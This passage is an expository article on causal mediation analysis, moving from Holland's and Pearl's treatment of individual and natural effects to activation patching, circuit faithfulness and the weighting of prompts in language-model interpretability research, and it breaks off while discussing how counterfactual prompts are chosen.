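# Unit-level counterfactuals and averaging over prompts in neural network mediation analysis

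## Why causal effects on individuals are normally out of reach

Mediation analysis is a method from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. It splits the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Epidemiologists and social scientists use it to study people, such as when they estimate how much of a drug's benefit comes from a change in what else the patient takes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, apply it to language models and treat the network's internal parts as mediators. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace the popularity of this approach to a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues.

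Mediation analysis came to neural network research with the custom of reporting an average effect. There is a good reason for this custom in medicine, where an experimenter can observe little about any single patient.

### One patient, two drugs

A patient with high blood pressure can take one of two drugs, an old one (0) or a new one (1). Y(0) is the blood pressure this patient would have after a month on the old drug, and Y(1) is the blood pressure the same patient would have after the same month on the new one. Statisticians call these the patient's potential outcomes. The causal effect of the new drug on the patient, relative to the old one, is Y(1) − Y(0). If Y(0) is 140 and Y(1) is 120, the effect is −20.

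The patient, however, takes only one of the drugs that month. The outcome under the other drug is a counterfactual, meaning an outcome that would have occurred under a condition that did not hold. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is impossible to observe both potential outcomes for any one unit (a person, a plot of land, a piece of equipment), and therefore impossible to observe the effect. Better instruments do not solve this problem. Giving the drugs in turn does not solve it by itself either, because the second reading then measures the outcome of a compound treatment, as the tutorial *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* points out. That treatment consists of the old drug, a wait, and then the new drug.

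Holland described two ways around the problem. One, which he called the "scientific solution", assumes that certain units or moments are interchangeable. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on believes that the switch did it, because the lamp was off a second ago and would presumably have stayed off. This belief assumes that the response does not depend on when the trial takes place and that the first trial does not affect the second. A laboratory scientist may instead prepare two samples so carefully that they can stand in for each other, then treat only one. Holland was clear that no amount of care proves such assumptions. They are often believable for lamps and samples, but it is harder to assume that a month on one drug leaves a patient unchanged, and two patients are seldom alike in everything that matters.

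The "statistical solution" gives up on the single unit and asks for the average effect over a population. Writing E for that average,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The left side needs both outcomes for every patient. The right side needs only the average outcome on each drug, and different patients can supply the two averages. Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that a large population contains four kinds of patient in equal numbers:

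| Kind of patient | Old drug, Y(0) | New drug, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| B | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| C | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| D | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Average | 145 | 135 | −10 |

If a coin toss decides who takes which drug, each group contains all four kinds in about equal shares. The group averages are then near 135 and 145, and their difference is near the true −10. If doctors instead reserve the new drug for kinds C and D, the treated and untreated patients both average 145, and the new drug appears to have no effect, however many patients take part. Randomisation makes the choice of drug independent of the potential outcomes, so the average among patients who got the new drug estimates what the average would be if everyone took it.

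The trial's average effect of −10 is correct, but it matches the individual effect only for kind D and has the wrong sign for kind C. Holland warned that when effects vary a good deal, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the unit someone cares about. The trial also does not reveal that kind C exists, because its data consist of two separate lists: pressures of 120, 130, 140 and 150 on the new drug, and pressures of 140 and 150 on the old. Pairing the same numbers differently (120 with 140, 130 with 140, 140 with 150, 150 with 150) gives effects of −20, −10, −10 and 0. The average is still −10, but in this population the drug harms nobody. No randomised trial of this design can tell the two populations apart, so it reveals neither the individual effects nor their spread.

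One way around this is to assume that the effect is the same for every unit, so that the average effect is also each unit's effect. Holland noted that an experimenter can partly check this assumption by estimating the average effect separately in several subpopulations. The assumption is false if the averages differ and may be plausible if they agree, though effects could still vary within each subpopulation in ways that averaging hides.

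The average effect became the standard quantity because experiments could estimate it. The textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference* collects remarks by statisticians that show the shift toward averages. Jerzy Neyman defined individual effects in 1923, but by 1935 he was calling the question of effects on single plots "uninteresting and academic" so long as the average yields were the same. In 1974, Donald Rubin took the average to be the typical effect one wants. Morgan and Harding explained in 2006 that attention moves to aggregates because individual effects are usually impossible to estimate well.

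### Effects that pass through something else

Mediation makes the difficulty worse. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that has headache as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or strengthen or weaken the drug. Some of the drug's effect on the disease therefore passes through the aspirin.

Let 0 now stand for no drug and 1 for the drug. Write M(0) and M(1) for the aspirin doses a given patient would take in each case, and Y(a, m) for the patient's outcome with drug status a and aspirin dose m. The three comparisons that follow all start from the patient without the drug, taking the aspirin dose they would take without it.

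- The **total effect** is the change when the patient gets the drug and takes aspirin accordingly: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).
- The **natural direct effect** is the change when the patient gets the drug but keeps to the aspirin of the untreated state: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).
- The **natural indirect effect** is the change when the patient gets no drug but takes the aspirin that the drug would have led to: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

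Natural effects let each patient's own habits set the aspirin dose, whereas the experimenter fixes one dose for everybody in what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl imagined a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because it keeps aspirin at its untreated level of zero, where the drug does nothing, but the controlled direct effect at a positive dose is not zero.

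The same patient shows that the two natural effects need not add up to the total. Score recovery as 1 and illness as 0, and suppose that aspirin alone cures nothing. Then the direct and indirect effects are both 0, but the total effect is 1, because the cure needs both the drug and aspirin. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug. Here the reverse direct effect is −1, because taking away the drug while keeping the aspirin turns recovery into illness. So the total is 0 − (−1) = 1. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, where effects are proportional to the size of the change and reversing the change flips the sign.

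To measure Y(0, M(1)), the experimenter must withhold the drug from a patient and give them exactly the amount of aspirin they would have taken on the drug. Nobody knows that amount without having treated the patient. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with the observation that the measurement requires testing the same people twice, with and without treatment, and that two separate groups are not enough, however well randomised. This problem is more serious than the one Holland describes for the total effect, because randomisation recovers the average total effect but cannot recover average natural effects without a further assumption.

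Pearl showed that experiments that randomise both drug and aspirin dose give the average direct effect if a certain assumption holds. Among patients who are alike in certain recorded respects, the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug must carry no information about how that patient would respond to any set combination of drug and aspirin. The average direct effect is then the drug's effect at each dose, weighted by how often untreated patients take that dose. But the assumption links what a patient does in one condition to what happens to the same patient in another, and researchers cannot observe both in any trial.

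### From patients to prompts

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and gives every possible next word or word fragment a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the continuation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a capable model completes with "Rome". This is the clean prompt, x. The counterfactual prompt, x′, is "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark and calls for "Paris". The pair of prompts is the unit, and the switch from x to x′ corresponds to the drug.

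The outcome metric is the number the analyst chooses to compute from the output. A common choice is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", which should be positive for the Colosseum and negative for the Louvre. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because the probability can miss parts of the network that make that answer less likely.

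A component is a part of the network whose contribution the analyst can replace. It may be a single neuron, an attention head (which carries information from one position in the text to another), or an edge (a connection from one part to a later one). On every run, a component produces an activation, which is a number or list of numbers that later parts take as input. The component mediates the prompt's effect on the answer, as the aspirin mediates the drug's effect on recovery.

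Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run. The analyst first runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the component's activation. The analyst then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites the component's activation with the saved one, and lets all later parts compute as usual from the inputs they receive. The change in the outcome metric, compared with an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt, is the natural indirect effect through that component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) also identifies this change with Pearl's quantity. No doctor could follow this procedure with aspirin, but it is possible with a network because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes, the network's output is fixed once the input and the intervention are fixed.

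| Effect | Formula | What the analyst runs, to compare with the ordinary Colosseum run |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)) | The Louvre prompt, with nothing replaced |
| Natural direct | Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x)) | The Louvre prompt, with the component at its Colosseum activation |
| Natural indirect | Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)) | The Colosseum prompt, with the component at its Louvre activation |

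With the metric above, a component that carries the landmark's identity has a negative indirect effect, since its Louvre activation shifts the answer towards "Paris". The sign and the direction of patching vary between papers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* subtracts the patched result from the ordinary one, so the same drop is positive there. Zhang and Nanda patch in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the run on the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising and the recipe above noising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric and can pick out different components.

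A single component rarely accounts for a behaviour, so researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components and edges that together are supposed to produce it. The usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that survives when the analyst patches everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define it as

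faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

where m(full) is the outcome metric of the intact model, m(circuit) the metric with everything outside the circuit patched, and m(empty) the metric with every component patched. Suppose, to invent some numbers once more, that the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, −3 with everything patched, and 2.6 when only the circuit keeps its clean activations. Faithfulness is then 5.6 / 7, or 0.8. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this metric, and 0 that it does no better than no circuit at all. Values above 1 are possible too, if the parts outside the circuit were holding the answer back.

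A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how the analyst ablates the rest of the model. The analyst can replace activations outside the circuit with those from a counterfactual prompt, their average over many prompts, or zeros, and can do this for whole components or only the edges between them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that these seemingly minor choices can considerably change the same circuit's score. A high score also doesn't show how much the intact model relies on the circuit, because other components may take over when the circuit is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore pairs faithfulness with a second measure, "kill", which is the effect of patching only the circuit.

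## Computing the effects of a component on one prompt

To find the total, direct and indirect effects for one prompt and one component, an analyst needs four values of the outcome metric, two from ordinary runs of the model and two from patched runs.

### Four runs

Take the Colosseum and Louvre prompts again, with an attention head as the component. The analyst runs the model on each prompt and saves the head's activations, then runs both prompts again with the two activations exchanged. The logit differences between "Rome" and "Paris" might look like this (the figures are invented):

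| Run | Prompt | Head's activation | Outcome | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colosseum | Colosseum | Y(x, M(x)), or Y(x) | 3.0 |
| 2 | Louvre | Louvre | Y(x′, M(x′)), or Y(x′) | −2.0 |
| 3 | Colosseum | Louvre | Y(x, M(x′)) | 1.8 |
| 4 | Louvre | Colosseum | Y(x′, M(x)) | −1.5 |

Each effect is a difference from run 1:

- total effect: −2.0 − 3.0 = −5.0
- natural indirect effect: 1.8 − 3.0 = −1.2
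- natural direct effect: −1.5 − 3.0 = −4.5

The indirect and direct effects sum to −5.7 rather than −5.0 because the head's Louvre activation lowers the metric more on the Colosseum prompt (by 1.2) than on the Louvre prompt (by 0.5, from −1.5 to −2.0).

Some papers define the natural indirect effect as the second of those changes, −0.5. Examples are *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) and *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020). They change the mediator with the treatment already in place, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total by construction: −4.5 − 0.5 = −5.0. Denoising, which patches the Louvre run, measures the same quantity with the opposite sign. Readers comparing two papers therefore need to check which definition each one uses, since the same four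 runs can give −1.2 or −0.5.

The analyst can save the activations of every component during the first two runs, so those runs don't need to be repeated for each component. Each component then requires two more runs. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads, so analyzing all of them takes 290 runs per pair of prompts.

### The nurse and the man

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this procedure to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They explicitly claimed to avoid Holland's problem, because an analyst can "manufacture outputs from the model under any conceivable interventions".

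Their subject was gender bias, mainly in GPT-2 models of several sizes. One prompt was "The nurse said that", and the metric was the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". The model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Vig and colleagues then replaced "nurse" with "man". The probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio 13.1. They defined the total effect as a proportional change,

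13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

They divided by the starting ratio because that ratio varied a great deal from prompt to prompt.

They put the direct and indirect effects through each neuron on the same scale by dividing the ratio from the patched run by 0.14 and subtracting 1.

The neuron experiments combined 17 templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … was fired because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. Vig and colleagues kept only professions that are a single token (a word or word fragment) in GPT-2. To make each counterfactual prompt, they replaced the profession with "man" if it was stereotypically female and with "woman" if it was stereotypically male. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress", from the total effect.

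The team studied attention heads using longer sentences from two existing collections, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The counterfactual prompt replaces "she" with "he". The mediator was the head's attention weights, which set how much the pronoun draws on each earlier word.

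Vig and colleagues also checked whether the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. This holds on every prompt only if switching the mediator changes the metric by the same amount under the clean and the counterfactual prompt. They plotted one change against the other for the attention heads on Winobias and fitted a line with a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78. The effects were therefore close to additive in that setting, which surprised them because the model is so non-linear. But the line leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so an analyst who wants the direct effect in a particular case should still compute it rather than subtract the indirect effect from the total.

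### What a study of people has to assume

Runs 3 and 4 have no counterpart in a trial on people. Statisticians call their outcomes cross-world because the treatment comes from one possible world and the mediator's value from another. Testing the same person twice would produce these outcomes only if everything returned to its earlier state between tests, which Andrews and Didelez note is rarely possible. A language model with fixed weights easily meets this condition because nothing from the first run carries over to the second unless the analyst puts it there.

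Randomising both the drug and the aspirin dose does not produce the missing outcome either. In the following invented example, a trial cannot tell population P from population Q:

| Population | Share of patients | Takes aspirin if untreated | Recovers on drug without aspirin | Recovers on drug with aspirin | Recovers on drug with own untreated aspirin dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | half | yes | no | yes | yes |
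| P | half | no | yes | no | yes |
| Q | half | yes | yes | no | no |
| Q | half | no | no | yes | no |

In both populations, half the patients take aspirin if untreated, half recover on the drug alone, and half recover on the drug with aspirin. A trial can establish all three figures. The outcome in the last column depends on how these traits combine in each patient, and its average is 100% in P and 0% in Q.

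Researchers fill this gap with assumptions. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that the average indirect effect can be identified from the data under a version of sequential ignorability. This version assumes that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that the mediator's value is as good as random among those who also received the same treatment. Imai and colleagues warned that the assumption may be too strong in many applied settings, and proposed a way to calculate how much a hidden common cause of the mediator and outcome would change the result.

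The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes four assumptions. An experiment can guarantee three of them by randomising the treatment and the mediator among people with the same characteristics. The fourth, cross-world independence, which an experiment cannot guarantee, is Pearl's condition that the aspirin dose a patient would take untreated carries no information about their response to the drug. Assuming this independence in the example above would give an average of 50% in the last column, which is wrong for both populations.

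Andrews and Didelez show how this assumption can fail in practice even when the others hold. They imagine a study of how much knee surgery improves quality of life by making people walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows walking in people who have not had the surgery. Surgery removes this effect, but it leaves carriers of the gene with more scarring, which lowers their quality of life. At any given walking speed, someone who would walk slowly without surgery would then tend to have a lower quality of life after it. Randomising the surgery cannot reveal this link, because researchers cannot observe both walking speed without surgery and quality of life after surgery in the same patient.

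Researchers can avoid the assumption by reporting bounds, the range of effects compatible with the data. In the example above, Andrews and Didelez's formula for yes-or-no variables gives bounds of 0% and 100% for the average in the last column. Researchers can also change the question and ask what would happen if each treated patient took an aspirin dose drawn at random from the doses that untreated patients take. A trial can estimate this average, which is 50% in both populations, but it no longer concerns patients' own doses. Most analyses of natural effects still rely on cross-world independence, according to *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026).

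An analyst of a deterministic network needs none of these assumptions, because they can compute both the mediator value and the outcome for every prompt. Researchers who study people need the assumptions to infer how the two are related, because their data never contain both for the same person. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the situation as almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis, because researchers know the causal model down to each parameter, can intervene as often as they like, and can read every variable.

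The difference is especially large for common causes that the treatment affects. *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024) notes that cross-world independence rules out any such common cause of mediator and outcome. Networks have many of these causes because the prompt changes the early layers, which then influence both a later component and the answer. In a study of people, such a cause would normally prevent researchers from estimating natural effects, even if they had measured it. The analyst of a network avoids this problem by letting the early layers run and then overwriting the component.

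### What the result depends on

The −1.2 in the worked example is specific to one counterfactual prompt, one metric and one component. Mueller and colleagues make this explicit in their notation for the indirect effect, which lists the metric, the input, the mediator and both of the mediator's values.

McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of whole layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took replacement activations from 15 other prompts, and the effect varied substantially depending on which counterfactual prompt they used. Each effect was exact for the particular change in activation that produced it.

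The choice of metric can alter the apparent size of an effect just as much. The total effect for the nurse is about 93 on Vig and colleagues' ratio scale. Between the same two runs, the logit difference between "he" and "she" changes by about 4.6. Vig and colleagues also tried rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 and subtracting one from the other, which gives a change of 1.6 out of a possible 2. Whether direct and indirect effects add up also depends on the scale, because contributions that add in logits multiply in probability ratios.

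The patched component can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in activation space. The effects of a component's parts need not add up to the effect of the whole. When Vig and colleagues patched neurons in GPT-2 small separately, the average indirect effects summed to 4.0, but patching all neurons at once gave an average indirect effect of 112.3.

### When the output is sampled text

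The prompt and the intervention determine the logits, but usually not the text, because the model converts the logits into probabilities and samples each token at random. If the outcome metric depends on the text, for example on whether an answer contains a certain claim, two runs can differ because of sampling alone. Comparing one text sampled with the patch to one sampled without it therefore mixes the effect of the patch with random variation from sampling.

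Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, remove the luck by holding the draws fixed. They use the Gumbel-max trick, which selects the next token as

token = the w with the largest value of logit(w) + U(w).

Each U(w) is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below u is exp(−exp(−u)). Choosing tokens this way gives exactly the model's usual probabilities, and all the randomness is in the numbers U, which the analyst can reuse. If "Rome" has a logit of 2.0 and a random number of 0.1, while "Paris" has 1.0 and 0.8, the totals are 2.1 and 1.8, so the model chooses "Rome". If a patch changes the logits to 1.5 and 1.2 and the random numbers stay the same, the totals become 1.6 and 2.0, so for this draw the patch changes the answer to "Paris".

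Ravfogel and colleagues also handle text generated without a record of the random numbers used. At each position, their algorithm draws random numbers that would have made the original model produce the observed token, then reuses them in the altered model. Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text, so this yields a distribution of counterfactual texts rather than one.

They applied the method to models altered by other techniques, including a version of GPT-2 XL edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Texts that began with the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences should have stayed the same, but the original and counterfactual versions differed by 10–15% in normalised edit distance, a measure of how much of one text must change to produce the other. For 75 generated sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome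 and the rest left it in Paris.

This method needs the kind of assumption that the network seemed to make unnecessary. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can give the same results for every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals for a given text. Samplers with identical probabilities can therefore imply different answers about what the model would have written. If the analyst samples with the Gumbel method and stores the random numbers, as *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does to generate altered versions of student writing, the counterfactual follows from the program that ran. For text from any other sampler, the Gumbel version is a modelling choice, which Ravfogel and colleagues defend on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in research on human choice.

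The choice affects the results. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends the Gumbel method partly because it keeps the original token whenever that token's odds against its rivals have improved. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), however, notes that random numbers inferred from an observed token always make that token more probable in the counterfactual run than fresh draws would, so the text tends to change less.

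An analyst can avoid the issue by using a metric computed directly from the logits, as in the Colosseum example. An analyst who needs only the average over random draws can also sample each condition independently. This is Holland's statistical solution again, and it does not show what would have happened on a particular draw.

### Approximations and unnatural activations

Two runs per component become expensive when a model has millions of neurons or edges. Attribution patching estimates the indirect effect instead of computing it. It multiplies the change in the component's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation starts to move:

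estimated effect = (M(x′) − M(x)) × gradient at M(x).

For a component with several activations, the analyst sums these products. Computing the effects of every component then takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which gives all the gradients together.

The estimate is exact only if the metric changes at a constant rate between M(x) and M(x′). Suppose a single neuron has an activation of 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the counterfactual one, and the metric on the clean prompt is 3 − 0.3a² for activation a. Patching lowers the metric from 3 to 1.8, an effect of −1.2. The gradient at 0 is 0, so attribution patching gives an effect of 0. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, counts attribution patching among the efficient approximations. The size of its error is unknown even for a single unit, unless the analyst also runs the real patch.

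Exact patching has a different weakness. It can put the network into a state that no prompt produces. The component's new activation comes from a real prompt, but it may never occur together with the network's other activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose that the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One prompt gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Taking the first neuron's activation from the first prompt and the second neuron's from the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Exhaustive patching of this kind is certain to produce states outside the circle.

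The indirect effect still has an exact value here, because the network computes an output for any activations, but we may learn nothing from the response about how the network behaves on real prompts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the dispute. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally dormant, while Wu and colleagues questioned how often this happens. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activation, which is a reason to trust small replacements more than large ones.

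### Exact effects of zero

Even on natural activations, an exactly computed effect can be a poor measure of what a component does. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network. A component x copies the input u, and the output is x plus the contribution of a backup. The backup contributes 0 when x equals u, and contributes u otherwise. When u is 5, x supplies the whole output of 5. If the analyst sets x to 0, the backup supplies 5 instead, so the measured effect is 0.

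Real models do something similar. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and other layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A small indirect effect can therefore mean either that a component is unimportant or that the network compensates for its loss.

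Mueller calls this kind of backup "preemption" and distinguishes it from overdetermination, in which two causes act at once and either would be enough. If two neurons each push a later neuron to its maximum, patching one of them changes almost nothing, but patching both changes a lot. Testing every combination of components would find such pairs, but there are far too many combinations to test. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up enough for each to be detectable.

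Effects are also not always transitive. In an example Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a neuron can strongly affect a second neuron that strongly affects the answer, yet have little effect on the answer itself.

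For this reason, Mueller sometimes measures the effect on an intermediate component instead of the answer. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found an internal feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but the resulting circuit did not show how the model builds that feature from the prompt. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome metric. The new circuit contained components missing from the first one, including a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences in any order, to detectors of increasing sequences.

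## Choosing the prompts and their counterfactual partners

An effect computed for a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre is specific to that pair. Researchers usually want a broader result, such as how much an attention head contributes when the model retrieves the locations of landmarks. They therefore average the effect over many pairs, and the result depends on which pairs they include and how they weight them.

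### What the average refers to

Write S(x, x′) for the indirect effect through one component on the pair (x, x′). Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the component's importance as the expected value

μ = E[S(x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D.

D is a joint distribution that assigns a probability to each pair of a clean prompt x and a counterfactual partner x′. To specify it, the analyst first chooses the probability of each x, then the probability of each x′ given that x.

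A head's importance is undefined until D is specified. If a head has an effect of −2 on some pairs and 0 on others, its importance can be anything from −2 to 0, depending on D. A head's importance is the same for every D only if the head has the same effect on every pair.

An analyst who only wants to describe the prompts in hand can average the effects over all of them, and that average is as exact as the individual effects. For example, someone interested only in Vig and colleagues' 2,873 profession prompts can run them all and doesn't need to estimate the average from a sample.

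More often the prompts stand for a wider population, such as all English sentences with a certain structure. The average then estimates μ, which requires some link between the prompts the analyst ran and the ones they didn't. Random sampling provides such a link, but datasets built from templates are rarely random samples of sentences. Ten thousand prompts made from 15 templates contain thousands of random choices of names, but only 15 sentence frames, which someone chose rather than sampled at random.

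*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits with the much-studied indirect object identification (IOI) task. The prompt names two people and repeats one of the names, as in "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", and the model should continue with the other name. Suppose that patching head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9) changes the answer. Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening on this head changes the model's behaviour under the tested conditions, but they would need further tests to conclude that the finding holds on all prompts of this type.

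They also hold that patching normally supports only claims about averages, and that a claim about what one particular prompt would have produced requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This objection is strong for sampled text whose random draws are unknown, but much weaker for a metric computed from the logits. Generalizing from the tested prompts to others is harder.

### Templates, natural text and weights

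With templates, the analyst knows the right answer in advance and can change one word while keeping the rest of the sentence the same. Corresponding words also sit at the same positions in both prompts, which makes it easy to patch one position at a time. However, templates cover a narrow range of language. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated their IOI prompts from 15 templates, each with the names in two orders, and kept only names, places and objects that are single tokens.

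Natural text is closer to the input a model receives in use, but an ordinary sentence has no obvious counterfactual partner, and two ordinary sentences usually differ in many ways. A reasonable compromise is to use templates to find a component and then check its effect on natural sentences that require the same answer.

Wherever the prompts come from, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each one. In an invented example, head A has an average effect of −2.0 on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in" and −0.4 on prompts such as "To see the Colosseum, book a flight to". Head B's average effects are −1.0 and −1.2, respectively. The dataset contains 100 prompts of the first form and 400 of the second, but the first form accounts for 70% of such prompts in real use.

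| Weighting | Weight of the first template | Head A | Head B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per prompt | 20% | −0.72 | −1.16 | B |
| Equal per template | 50% | −1.20 | −1.10 | A |
| By frequency of use | 70% | −1.52 | −1.06 | A |

Head A ranks first whenever the first template has more than four ninths of the weight. Even though all the unit-level effects are exact, which head matters more depends on the weights the analyst chooses.

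The default is usually to weight every prompt equally, which suits a study of the dataset itself. In other studies, it lets a template dominate the average merely because more words fit its slots. Weighting every template equally prevents this, but the result then depends on how the analyst divides sentences into templates, since two nearly identical templates count twice. Weighting prompts by how often they occur in use is the natural choice for predicting how a component affects a deployed model, but it requires usage data and gives little weight to rare prompts, even if those are the ones people worry about.

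An analyst can oversample rare prompts and still estimate the average over the original population by weighting the results. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study the errors of GPT-2 small on IOI, but the model made only 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. They evaluated their circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the 99,116 correct answers. They then gave each correct answer about ten times the weight of an error, because the sample included only about a tenth of the correct answers.

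### Prompts that the model gets wrong

Analysts commonly keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Prompts on which a model fails to recall a landmark's location are of little use for studying how it recalls such locations. Errors can also make the average harder to interpret, because a component that supports the right answer on most prompts may support a wrong one on others.

With this filter, the average covers only the model's successes, not its behaviour on the whole task. If the analyst filters separately for two models, each is left with a different set of prompts, so a difference between their averages may come from the prompts rather than from the models.

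Zhang and colleagues measured how well circuits account for a model's errors, testing one circuit found by hand and several found by automated methods. They replaced activations outside each circuit with averages. On IOI, the circuits chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Since only two names compete in this task, the circuits usually gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one.

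The automated methods used 13,000 prompts, weighted equally, without filtering out the 135 errors. Errors this rare barely affect an average. A head with an effect of −3 on every error and no effect on other prompts would have an average effect of about −0.03. Equal weighting had therefore already largely restricted the analysis to prompts that weren't errors, and removing the errors makes that restriction explicit.

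Giving errors more weight only partly helped. When Zhang and colleagues gave them half the total weight in one of the automated methods, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The gap also appears where errors are common. Google's Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the discovery prompts wrong on a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

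Part of the gap arises because models often make errors when two answers have almost the same logit, so any small discrepancy between circuit and model can change the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers whose logits were similarly close. One circuit in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct answers but on only 46.7% of these close cases, below its 54.9% on errors. On IOI, however, the gap remained after matching.

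The hand-made IOI circuit lacked components that matter mainly for errors. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a prompt position, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. An analyst who looks only at correct answers would have little reason to include these components.

Some of these errors depended on a word that the template treats as filler. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that only the enlarged circuit reproduced and altered what the added heads read from the position of the object being given. In a sentence about giving someone a bone, for example, the heads received what they would have read if the object had been a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Averaging over randomly chosen objects hides this dependence, but a result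 averaged over prompts about a single object would be specific to that object.

Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, fixing that split before comparing circuits, and reporting results and prompt counts for both groups. This advice applies equally to average effects. Researchers who follow it can still answer the narrower question about prompts the model gets right, and show readers how far that answer extends to the rest.

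### Choosing the counterfactual partner

The partner determines which difference between prompts the effect measures. For an IOI prompt, one option is to swap the names, which still repeats one of them. Another is to use three different names, as in "Mary and John went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", which repeats no name.

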